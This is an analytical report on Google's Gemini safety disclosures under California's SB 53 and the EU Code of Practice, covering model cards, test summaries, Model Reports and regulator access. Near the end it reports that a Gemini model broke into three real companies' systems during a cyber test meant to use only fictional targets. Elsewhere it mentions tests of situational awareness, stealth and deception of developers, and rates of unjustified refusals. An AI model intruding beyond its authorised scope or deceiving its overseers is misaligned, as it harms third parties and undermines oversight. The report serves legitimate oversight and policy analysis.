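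Google's motive for choosing each comparison is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the previous large model and 3.8 Flash was more recent, so there are legitimate reasons to compare Argon with either. Google could settle the matter by publishing both models' scores for every test. Until it does, a comparison with only one of them doesn't show that Argon beats both.

Google describes Argon's safeguards in five pages. Zvi complains that it keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets, and he is right that this makes the design hard to assess. But some vagueness is defensible because a precise description could help attackers as well as competitors. SB 53 allows redactions to keep information from either group.

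The complaint is less convincing for the report as a whole. Another eight pages describe tests of whether the safeguards cover the right kinds of cyber and CBRN requests and withstand deliberate attacks. The Gemini 3 Pro report had no such results. Readers who know how often a safeguard fails, and under what conditions, can judge it without knowing how Google built it, so the scale of those scores matters more than the missing design details.

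The criticism that Google's results lack independent replication follows from the secrecy about testers, and the Gemini 3 Pro report largely supports it. Google chose the outside groups, summarised their findings and judged them consistent with its own. It did not link to any reports by the groups themselves, so although the testing is independent in its methods, the public learns about it only from Google.

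Other researchers could try to replicate RE-Bench and the tests of stealth and situational awareness, because these come from published papers. They could not repeat the cyber tests from the report alone, because Google describes the challenges without publishing them. The report's main finding concerns Argon without its safeguards, which they could not test unless Google gave them special access.

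Time is another obstacle to repeating Google's tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Neon replaces both Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neon came out 36 days after Argon's broad release, so a research group that needed two months to repeat the tests on Argon would have finished after Google had replaced it.

### The training-content summary for Gemini 3

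Neither full safety report covers training data in the way the EU requires. Google provides this information for the Gemini 3 Pro family in a single separate summary on the AI Office's template. As the template requires, the summary covers the main sources of the data, but it need not list individual works or name licensing partners.

The summary is of limited use for learning about a particular model. Google refers readers to the individual model cards for details, but these tend to describe data only in general terms. Zvi, for example, sums up the description of data in Argon's card as "the usual variety of data sources".

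Google may have published the public summary late. The summary is from 2026, but it was due by the day Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market. If that was the model's release day, 18 November 2025, and this was the first version, the summary was at least 44 days late. However, the 2026 document could be an update of a summary that was published on time.

Google could not simply rely on the Gemini 3 document for Argon unless it had trained Argon on the same content.

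## Gemini models released with a model card and no full report

Between its full safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026), Google released five models in the main Gemini line with a model card and apparently no full report: 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash. It ran a full set of severe-risk tests on 3.1 Pro and put some of the scores in the card. For the four Flash models, it relied mainly on tests of another model and published only its conclusions. Relying on another model's tests was easy to justify for 3 Flash, but became harder to justify once Flash models began to outperform the model Google had tested.

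### Which models have a full report

On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had been available for five months.

Google published a full report on its next Flash model between 2 and 21 days after releasing the model on 13 August. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has a table of severe-risk results. In a copy of the card from 15 August, Google DeepMind promised to publish a full report "shortly", and by 3 September it had added a link to that report. Two other Gemini models, 3 Pro and Argon, also have full reports.

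The cards for the other five models link to no report of their own.

| Model | Whose severe-risk tests Google relied on | What Google reported in the card |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 3 Pro's | Conclusion only |
| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Its own | Results in five domains, with a few scores |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3.1 Pro's, plus its own cyber tests | Conclusions only |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.1 Pro's, plus its own cyber tests | Conclusions only |
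| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash's | Conclusion only |

Google also refers to the tests of 3.1 Pro in the card for a smaller model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*.

### The argument for Gemini 3 Flash

In the card for 3 Flash, Google DeepMind justified the release in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical capability level.
2. Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.
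3. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore unlikely to reach any of the levels, so Google can rely on the results for 3 Pro and deploy it.

This argument is sensible if 3 Flash is weaker in every relevant area. But its second step is about general capability, while each critical level is about a particular kind of harm. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at, say, finding flaws in software. Google published no severe-risk scores for 3 Flash, so readers can't rule this out.

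The argument also gives only an upper limit. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and so had the older 2.5 Pro, which 3 Flash "significantly outperforms" on general benchmarks, so 3 Flash may well have crossed it too. Google does not mention alert thresholds in the card, so someone who read only the card would not learn that 3 Pro, the model 3 Flash is based on, had crossed one.

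Price also affects the comparison, because Google judges cyber risk by how far a model would reduce the cost of an attack. A slightly weaker model that is much cheaper to run could therefore be more useful to an attacker. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported in the 3.1 Pro card that the model did considerably worse on cyber tasks in its Deep Think mode, which spends longer on reasoning, once the extra running costs were counted. There is no sign in the 3 Flash card that Google adjusted for that model's lower running costs.

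### Gemini 3.1 Pro's own tests

Google could not use the same argument for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it described the model as its most advanced for complex tasks and significantly better than 3 Pro. So it ran a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and summarised the results in a table.

| Domain | Result for 3.1 Pro | Important detail left out |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and actionable answers, but not new or complete enough at critical stages | Any score |
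| Cyber | Better than 3 Pro; above the alert threshold and below the critical level | Any score |
| Harmful manipulation | A highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, the same as 3 Pro | Number of participants |
| Machine-learning research | An average of 1.27 on RE-Bench, against 1.04 for 3 Pro | The alert threshold |
| Misalignment | Almost 100% on three tests of situational awareness that no other model had solved consistently | Scores on the other tests |

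The odds ratio compares the model with non-AI material, but it does not mean the model changed 3.6 times as many minds. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading the non-AI material, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the model. Google does not give the actual percentages in the card.

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human reference solution. In one task, the model had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The original script ran in 300 seconds, the human solution in 94 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 47. Google concluded that the model's average score was still below the alert threshold. It had described 3 Pro as "substantially" below that threshold but didn't use the word for 3.1 Pro. The omission may be accidental, but the average had risen by 22% in three months, and readers who don't know the threshold can't tell whether another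 gain of that size would cross it.

Google's choice of figures is strange because it gives a running time to the second in a domain where the model was below the alert threshold, but no figure for cyber, where the model was above the threshold and had improved on 3 Pro.

For more detail than the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report. That report helps explain the methods, but Google wrote it before releasing 3.1 Pro, so the summary in the model card is the only account of 3.1 Pro's own results.

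### The Gemini 3.1 Pro card against the checklist

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the first of these models released under SB 53. The table compares its model card with the checklist of public items but leaves out the standing duties. The comparison assumes that the model exceeded California's computing threshold and counted as new or substantially modified.

| Item | In the card? | What Google provides |
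|---|---|---|
| 1. Website address | Yes | Links to several Google sites |
| 2. A way to contact Google | No | Nothing |
| 3. Release date | Partly | The month in which Google published the card |
| 4. Supported languages | No | A multilingual safety score, but no list |
| 5. Kinds of output | Yes | Text |
| 6. Intended uses | Yes | Four kinds of application, including advanced coding |
| 7. Restrictions and conditions | By link | Terms of use and the 3 Pro card |
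| 8. Severe-risk assessments | Yes | A short account of the approach and five domains |
| 9. Results | Yes | A conclusion for each domain, some with scores |
| 10. Part played by outsiders | No | Nothing |
| 11. Other steps under the Framework | Partly | A mention of safeguards and a link to the 3 Pro report |
| 12. Notice of redactions | Not applicable | No marked redactions |
| 14. Training-content summary | No | A link to the 3 Pro card; the summary is a separate document |
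| 15. Summarised Model Report | Partly | High-level results, but little on safeguards |

The missing contact details and languages are minor, since Google could publish them elsewhere on its website.

The card's failure to mention outside evaluators is more serious. Google describes manual testing by specialists who "sit outside of the model development team", but that does not make them independent of the company. Google DeepMind's later card for 3.6 Flash says that the equivalent teams belong to its Trust & Safety organisation. The Gemini 3 Pro report covers outside testing of 3 Pro, not 3.1 Pro. If no outsiders tested 3.1 Pro for severe risks, Google could have met the requirement by saying so in one sentence. Because it didn't, readers can't tell whether there was no outside testing or Google left the information out.

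### Flash models that beat the tested model

In the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind no longer claimed that the Flash model was less capable in every area. It acknowledged that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", but said it had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in frontier safety compared with 3.1 Pro. Google repeated this argument almost word for word for 3.6 Flash in July.

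In both cards, Google also called 3.1 Pro its most generally capable model at the time of publication. Its own benchmark table for 3.6 Flash makes that hard to accept:

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSWE (longer software projects) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
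| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| GDPVal-AA (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 |
| Long-context test, 128,000 tokens | 84.9% | 77.3% | 91.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in Google's full table. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all but the long-context test shown here. Both Flash models cost less than 3.1 Pro. Output from 3.6 Flash costs $7.50 per million tokens, compared with $12 for 3.1 Pro.

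Google can partly answer this, because a model could improve on all of the benchmarks without becoming more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Google chose the benchmarks, most of them concern coding and office work, and none tests knowledge of biology or chemistry. For cyber attacks, Google ran extra tests on both Flash models in addition to the comparison, because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold. It concluded that both were below the critical level.

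Google's case for releasing 3.6 Flash is weakest on machine-learning research, one of the domains its Framework covers. The model scored about 50% higher than 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench. Google mentions no additional tests in this domain and does not explain why such a gain was not material. It may have had a good explanation, since a model can do well on engineering tasks without being able to replace a research team. But Google bases its case on what "our assessments have shown" and publishes nothing from those assessments.

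The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, because its exemption for similarly safe models allows only minor gains on relevant benchmarks. A 21-percentage-point rise on MLE-Bench would be hard to call minor. It is not publicly known whether Google claimed the exemption for 3.6 Flash.

Google's release schedule may have contributed to the problem. The company's practice works best when a large flagship comes first and smaller models follow, as 3 Flash followed 3 Pro. But the next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was repeatedly delayed and still had no release date in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Gemini 3.7 Flash Launched; Google Still Silent On Delayed Flagship Model*. Without it, Google compared each new Flash model with a flagship from February.

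Google tested 3.1 Pro in February, two months before it added tracked capability levels to the Framework, and the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash don't mention those levels. A model can be below a critical level and still reach the tracked level beneath it, so Google's conclusions about the critical levels don't show whether a model has reached a tracked level.

### What the tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash add

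Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash and came out 23 days after it. Its full evaluation is therefore the best available check on the conclusions that Google published without scores for 3.6 Flash.

The conclusions about critical levels are well supported. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than 3.6 Flash on most of the benchmarks in its card, yet Google found that it reached no tracked or critical capability level. In machine-learning research, it could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole project without human help. If 3.7 Flash was below every level, its weaker predecessors probably were too.

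The evaluation also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for CBRN risks as well as for cyber attacks, which readers of the earlier cards would not have expected. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google classified the model as below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it to get certain details.

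In February, 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold. Google's claim in July that 3.6 Flash showed no material increase over 3.1 Pro could still be right, because 3.7 Flash improved on its predecessor in the biology tests that Google listed (82.1% against 76.1% on LABBench2, for example). Google may also have changed the threshold when it revised the Framework in April. But the published evidence does not rule out that 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash crossed the threshold before 3.7 Flash did.

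In the same table, Google says it could rule out the tracked level for CBRN because the model lacked the depth "necessary to complete priority harm journeys". It's unclear how this fits with experts getting usable information for the whole of a harmful scenario. The two levels may involve different scenarios, but Google doesn't explain this in the card.

3.7 Flash crossed the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber, and Google released its successor, 3.8 Flash, 20 days later. In the card for 3.1 Pro, Google had described its alert thresholds as a "safety buffer" for models developed before the next round of tests. By that reasoning, 3.8 Flash had no buffer in either domain.

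Yet Google DeepMind reports no additional tests of 3.8 Flash in either domain. It says only that its assessments found no material increase over 3.7 Flash, and that 3.7 Flash had reached none of the levels. It does not mention in the 3.8 card that 3.7 Flash had crossed two alert thresholds. The unpublished assessments may have covered both domains thoroughly, but a few published scores would have been most useful for this release.

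### Everyday safety and training data

The cards contain figures on everyday safety, which SB 53 does not require. The table shows the percentage-point change from the earlier model in Google's automated tests. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Violations across languages | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
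| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Google's descriptions can be more favourable than the figures. Google said 3.1 Pro outperformed 3 Pro on safety and tone, although violations rose very slightly in two of the three safety tests. It called 3.8 Flash's decline in other languages slight, but violations rose by 5.4 points, the largest increase in any of these cards and almost as large as the improvement reported for 3.6 Flash. Google says its reviewers found that most of the flagged responses were false alarms or not egregious.

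Google leaves out the underlying rates, as it did in the April 2025 card. Adding up the changes from card to card doesn't give a reliable trend, since Google warns that it keeps revising the tests and that results in different cards are not directly comparable.

Information on training data is even harder to find. The card for 3.8 Flash refers the reader to the card for 3.7 Flash, which leads to 3.6 Flash, then 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and finally 3 Pro. The description in this sixth card is dated November 2025 in Google's index, but some of 3.8 Flash's training data is from as late as March 2026, so the description can't cover all of it.

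The severe-risk arguments do not have this problem. Google compared both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash directly with 3.1 Pro, so it would not miss a series of gains merely because each was small. Every Flash model in the group is only one comparison away from a model that Google tested in full.

### What a summary can leave out

SB 53 requires a summary of the severe-risk assessments and their results. Critics want enough detail about the methods and scores to judge whether the conclusions are right. The difference is clearest in Google's public accounts of its cyber tests. Every model from 3 Pro to 3.7 Flash either crossed the alert threshold in those tests or came after a model that had.

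| Model | What Google published about its cyber tests |
|---|---|
| 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, with 75 attempts at each; none of 13 simulated attacks completed |
| 3.1 Pro | More capable than 3 Pro, but below the critical level |
| 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | Additional testing; below the critical level |
| 3.8 Flash | No separate result |

A statement that a model "remains below the cyber CCL" reports a result and probably satisfies the law on that item. But the reader doesn't know which challenges Google used, how many the model solved or how close it came to the CCL. If Google had made a mistake, nobody outside the company could find it from the card.

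Relying on another model's tests widens this gap. The law covers only the assessments that Google carried out, and the Framework lets Google skip a new full assessment if it decides that a gain in capability is not material. Google may then have only a short comparison to summarise. California could challenge a misleading claim, but readers cannot check Google's decision.

### The dispute over short cards

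Some criticism of the cards has been careless. *Model Drop*, in the newsletter handyai, said that Google had not published a safety card for 3.5 Flash or committed to a date for one, but Google's index lists a card for the model on 19 May, its release day. *Model Drop* also criticized Google for not disclosing the model's classification under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's, not Google's. A complaint about the missing full report would have been fair.

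The better case against short cards comes from earlier disputes. Kevin Bankston warned in 2025 that versions adapted from one model can behave very differently, and the CBRN result for 3.7 Flash gives his warning more weight. The 60 British lawmakers asked for an evaluation report on every release. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about Argon, that scores mean little to readers who don't know the thresholds, applies more strongly to cards with no severe-risk scores. These critics would need more than Google's word that it had looked for the right dangers, though they would not need 200 pages on each Flash model.

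Google also has good reasons to keep some documents short. It released 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash within 43 days. Repeating expert interviews and a study with hundreds of participants for each one would leave testers less time for models with new capabilities, and Google might replace the model before the results arrived. Long reports that repeat the same methods would also make the few new findings harder to spot. A short card seems adequate for a model that is cheaper and weaker than one already tested, as 3 Flash was.

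A model card without a full report is less adequate for a new flagship or for a small model that outperforms the old one. Google could fix most of the problem without writing a full report by publishing the scores behind its comparison of the new model and the tested model, side by side. For 3.6 Flash, that might mean a table with one row for each risk domain. Google already published a table of results for 3.7 Flash on release day and added a longer report within three weeks, even though it replaced that model after less than two months.

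## What regulators receive and the public does not

The most detailed account of a Gemini model's risks should be the unredacted Model Report, which the public never sees. By signing the Code of Practice, Google committed to giving the AI Office one for each model that falls under the EU's safety rules. Google must also send California's disaster agency summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, along with reports of critical incidents. The American and British governments can test models before release only if Google lets them. Google has confirmed American access to Argon and a British minister has confirmed British testing of it, but neither gave results.

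### What a Model Report contains

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists what a signatory must put in the report, including how the company wants the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message).

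Google must also give regulators its case for releasing the model. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the remaining safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it reached the decision and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision. The equivalent passage in the public report on Gemini 3 Pro was only a brief statement.

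Google must also give the AI Office fuller evidence than it publishes. This should include every test result that helps the office understand the risks, with a description of the tasks, the scoring and the methods Google used to draw out the model's full ability. For each relevant test, Google must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection matters because a company could otherwise pick reassuring examples.

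A compliant Model Report would answer several questions that Google's public documents leave open.

| Question left open in public | What the AI Office should receive |
|---|---|
| How far did Gemini 3 Pro get in the 13 simulated attacks it failed to complete? | All relevant results, the scoring method and random samples |
| How did the version that outsiders tested differ from the final one? | Scores compared across versions of the model |
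| Did anyone outside Google test Gemini 3.1 Pro for severe risks? | The evaluators' available reports, or Google's justification for using none |
| Did Google treat Gemini 3.6 Flash as "similarly safe" to an older model? | A justification against the Code's criteria |
| How much do Argon's safeguards reduce the risk? | A comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out |

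The AI Office should receive the outside evaluators' own reports where confidentiality agreements allow, whereas the public knows what most of these groups found only from Google's summaries. The evaluators decide whether to publish their reports.

In the Model Report, Google must also describe the techniques it intends to use over the next six months to develop the model further, how later models may differ, and what new safeguards it will add. If Google has found a more efficient design or a new way of improving its models, it may have to explain that as well, because the discovery could change the risks from other models. A competitor would probably learn more from this information than from the test scores.

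The Code sets no minimum length, and detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a Model Report on a small Flash model could be short. But the requirements on samples, scoring and justification make it much harder to give only a conclusion than it is under California's duty to publish a "summary".

### When it is due

Google must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. Google may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Protecting trade secrets is not a valid reason for redaction here, although it is under California's law and in the Code's public summaries.

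Google can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must immediately send an interim report with its justification for the release and any material changes to the wider risks, but the test results and the description of the safeguards can follow later. The AI Office could therefore have Google's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while people are already using the model.

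For Argon, the deadline depends on whether Google first placed it on the EU market during the restricted stage.

| First day on the EU market | Model Report due | Latest date with the permitted delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | 30 September | 21 October |
| 13 October 2026 | 13 October | 3 November |

The later dates count every weekday as a business day.

Google must update the report if it has reason to think its justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or by new tools that make the model more capable. If Google changes a model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed version on the market. It must share each update with the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

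Google must also update the safety documentation for its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, or where the company will release a more capable model within a month. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the six-month mark in August 2026. Argon may no longer be one of Google's most capable models when it reaches six months, since Carbon followed within weeks.

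The AI Office should also receive Google's unredacted safety framework within five business days of its approval. The Code requires the framework to estimate when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier any of its models has yet reached. Google published a rough forecast of this kind for cyber attacks in June 2025.

Google's signature shows that it accepted this timetable, but not that it has met it. Outsiders can check the date on a model card, but they have no such date for a Model Report, so they cannot tell whether one arrived on time, arrived late or was never sent.

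### What the AI Office can ask for

Google keeps some documents that it must give to the AI Office only on request. They describe in detail the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards and, as far as Google knows, how the model fits into larger systems. Google must keep them for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. It must also be able to show how it made its main decisions on risk.

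The AI Act requires technical documentation that includes the amount of computing used in training. The AI Office can therefore obtain this figure, but it is not generally free to publish it. Outsiders lack the figure when they try to work out whether SB 53 applies to a Gemini model.

The Commission can also send binding requests for information, a power it first used in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training-content summary nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office.

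A company that receives a request is not being accused of anything, but it can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language report on the enforcement of the AI Act. Arab48 linked the 30 or more companies to questions about safety and security, while Mondaq linked them to questions about copyright.

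The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. Google was not among the companies named. It is unlikely to be in the copyright group, because it has published a training-content summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. It could still have received questions about safety, since Mondaq reports that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

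### How EU law protects the documents

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information in everything that signatories submit under the Code's safety chapter.

Anyone living in the EU can still ask the Commission for a document under the EU's rules on public access. The Commission can refuse if releasing the document would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can also release only part of the document.

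A request for a whole Model Report would probably fail on commercial grounds. It would be harder to refuse a request for only a letter or log entry recording when Google delivered the report, because the delivery date reveals nothing about how Gemini works. The date would show whether Google delivered the report on time, which outsiders cannot otherwise determine.

### California's confidential filings

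SB 53's public duties begin when a developer gives a third party access to a model. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before that, perhaps to write software or speed up its research. To cover this period, the law requires large developers to send a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

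The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the agency in writing. On the default schedule, Google would have owed three sets by the end of September 2026, assuming it had carried out assessments to summarise. The law sets no minimum length for the summaries or for the public transparency report.

Part of this subject is now public for Gemini because Google voluntarily included an assessment of AI research automation within the company in its Argon report. SB 53 requires Google to publish a safety framework that covers how it plans to manage the risks from internal use, but does not require it to publish its findings about those risks.

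Only agency staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request documents from state bodies. This exemption is stricter than the EU's arrangement, where an official must weigh a request against the reasons for refusing it.

The same exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident to the agency within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and mostly requires actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour and only if the deception shows a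 materially higher catastrophic risk.

From 1 January 2027 the agency must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about these incidents, and the attorney general must publish a similar report on warnings from employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal use, so the public will not get even an anonymous overview of those. The incident report may also reveal little about Gemini, because readers will not know whether any of the incidents involved Google.

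### Voluntary testing by governments

Government testers can try the model themselves, which no document makes possible. Google said on 30 September that it was taking part in "the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access", The Indian Express reported. Some cyber defenders were already receiving Argon by then, so "pre-release" can only mean before the broad release.

The process is voluntary, but a developer that declined to take part might reasonably fear being forced to suspend access to its models. According to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to models it had already released in June 2026, and set up the voluntary process afterwards.

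On 12 October, the day before the broad release, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the AI Security Institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the institute gets access before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers. Narayan's remarks do not establish when the institute received Argon, so the institute may have started its evaluations before the defenders got access or nearly two weeks after.

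This is still better than Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company told Time magazine it had shared with the institute only after the public release. With Argon, the public at least knew the British agency's name before most customers could use the model.

The access may not last. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan saying that Britain had spent the previous weeks working with the US government and AI companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further, saying that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the US and that British testing had since resumed. British ministers never confirmed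 a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express, and the reported request did not name Google.

Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Google stopped giving the institute its models, Britain could not use the EU's or California's law to get them back.

### Who gets what

In the table, "required" covers both legal duties and commitments under the Code. A dash means Google has no duty to supply the item to that audience. "Unverified" means Google has a duty to supply the item, but whether it has done so has not been established.

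| Item | Public | AI Office | California | US and UK testers | Delivered for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of severe-risk results | Required | Full results required | Uses the public copy | Use the public copy | Published, in varying detail |
| Training-content summary | Required | Uses the public copy | – | – | Published for the Gemini 3 Pro family |
| Safety framework | Required | Required, unredacted | Uses the public copy | Use the public copy | Public version published; unredacted copy unverified |
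| Model Report | Summary, only if necessary | Required | – | – | Unverified |
| Detailed description of architecture | – | Required on request | – | Voluntary | Unverified |
| Answers to information requests | – | Required when asked | – | – | Google not among the recipients named |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | – | – | Required | – | Unverified |
| Incident reports | Yearly anonymous report from California | Required | Required | – | Google says it told unnamed authorities about the intrusions of May 2026 |
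| Access to the model before broad release | – | – | – | Voluntary | Argon, to both governments |

The AI Office can also use its enforcement powers to test a model, but this is an investigative step rather than a routine part of a release. California has no equivalent access under SB 53 and relies more on what developers write.

### The intrusions of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its cyber capabilities. The security firm Irregular was running the test, which should have involved only fictional targets. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

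Irregular told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The public therefore found out roughly four months after the intrusions and at least seven weeks after Google did. In those weeks, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

Google said it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, with the model stopping itself in each case before doing further damage. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google also told the three companies, which the public still can't identify.

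Google's explanation covers the model's restraint, which is reassuring, but not the test's earlier failure to keep the model away from real companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents from Irregular's tests, so Google could clearly have done the same. A short delay while Irregular repaired its tests would have been sensible. But Irregular said in September that it had resolved the known problems weeks earlier, so the repairs don't justify Google's silence after that point.

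It is less clear whether Google broke a reporting rule. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. If Google first learned on 31 July, an initial report would have been due on 5 August. Google could argue that a breach without harm was not serious. Even then, the incident would look like what the Code calls a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A near miss can oblige a company to update its Model Report.

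Under Californian law, the intrusions probably did not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Google. Neither the EU nor the Californian rules required Google to tell the public about them.

Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities but did not specify which ones or when. The AI Office may have heard about the incident from Google within days, or it may have learned of it from the newspaper.

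### Reasons to keep the documents confidential

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold some of the evidence from the public. In tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, some experts obtained usable information about CBRN attacks. Random samples from those tests would help the AI Office judge the danger, but publishing them could help someone carry out an attack.

Trade secrets are a reasonable ground for withholding the architecture and the six-month plans, but companies can take the argument too far. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a comparison of AI developers' openness, asked for the five largest public datasets used to train the model. The recorded answer, that detailed reporting on training data could create security vulnerabilities, scored 0. The EU now requires providers to name their large public datasets, which suggests that the Commission did not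 consider this information too sensitive to publish.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A Model Report must cover the limitations of the safeguards and the conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold. Google's lawyers would probably want to soften such passages in a public document. Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that some of the industry's warnings might be marketing. A company that expects this response has an incentive to understate the dangers it sees in its models.

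The candour argument has limits, because officials can also punish a company for what it tells them in private. Google also published its awkward findings about Argon's capabilities, so at least for this model it did not think that an honest account had to be secret. Zvi quotes Google as saying that it expanded its reporting because managing the risks responsibly required "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

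### Reasons to publish more

Outside readers catch mistakes, such as the inconsistent number of stealth tests in the Gemini 3 Pro report. If the same discrepancy were in a Model Report, only a few officials could notice it, and they might be looking for something else.

The officials who receive these documents have a lot to read. If the EU's safety rules covered all three Flash models that Google released in the summer of 2026, the company would have had to send the AI Office three Model Reports in about six weeks, while the office was preparing its first information requests. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48, but the panel has to advise on the whole industry. The Californian agency also deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not give it a similar panel.

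Publication also helps people who have to protect themselves. If a report on how well Argon finds software flaws goes only to EU regulators, for example, hospitals get no warning from it.

These arguments support publishing basic facts about the Model Report, though not the whole document. Such facts include its delivery date, whether Google claimed the exemption for similarly safe models, and which outside groups took part in the testing. None of this would help an attacker. Google has shown it can name some testers. Google DeepMind (2025) identified Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as groups that test its models, including Gemini 3, a month after its safety report left most testers anonymous.

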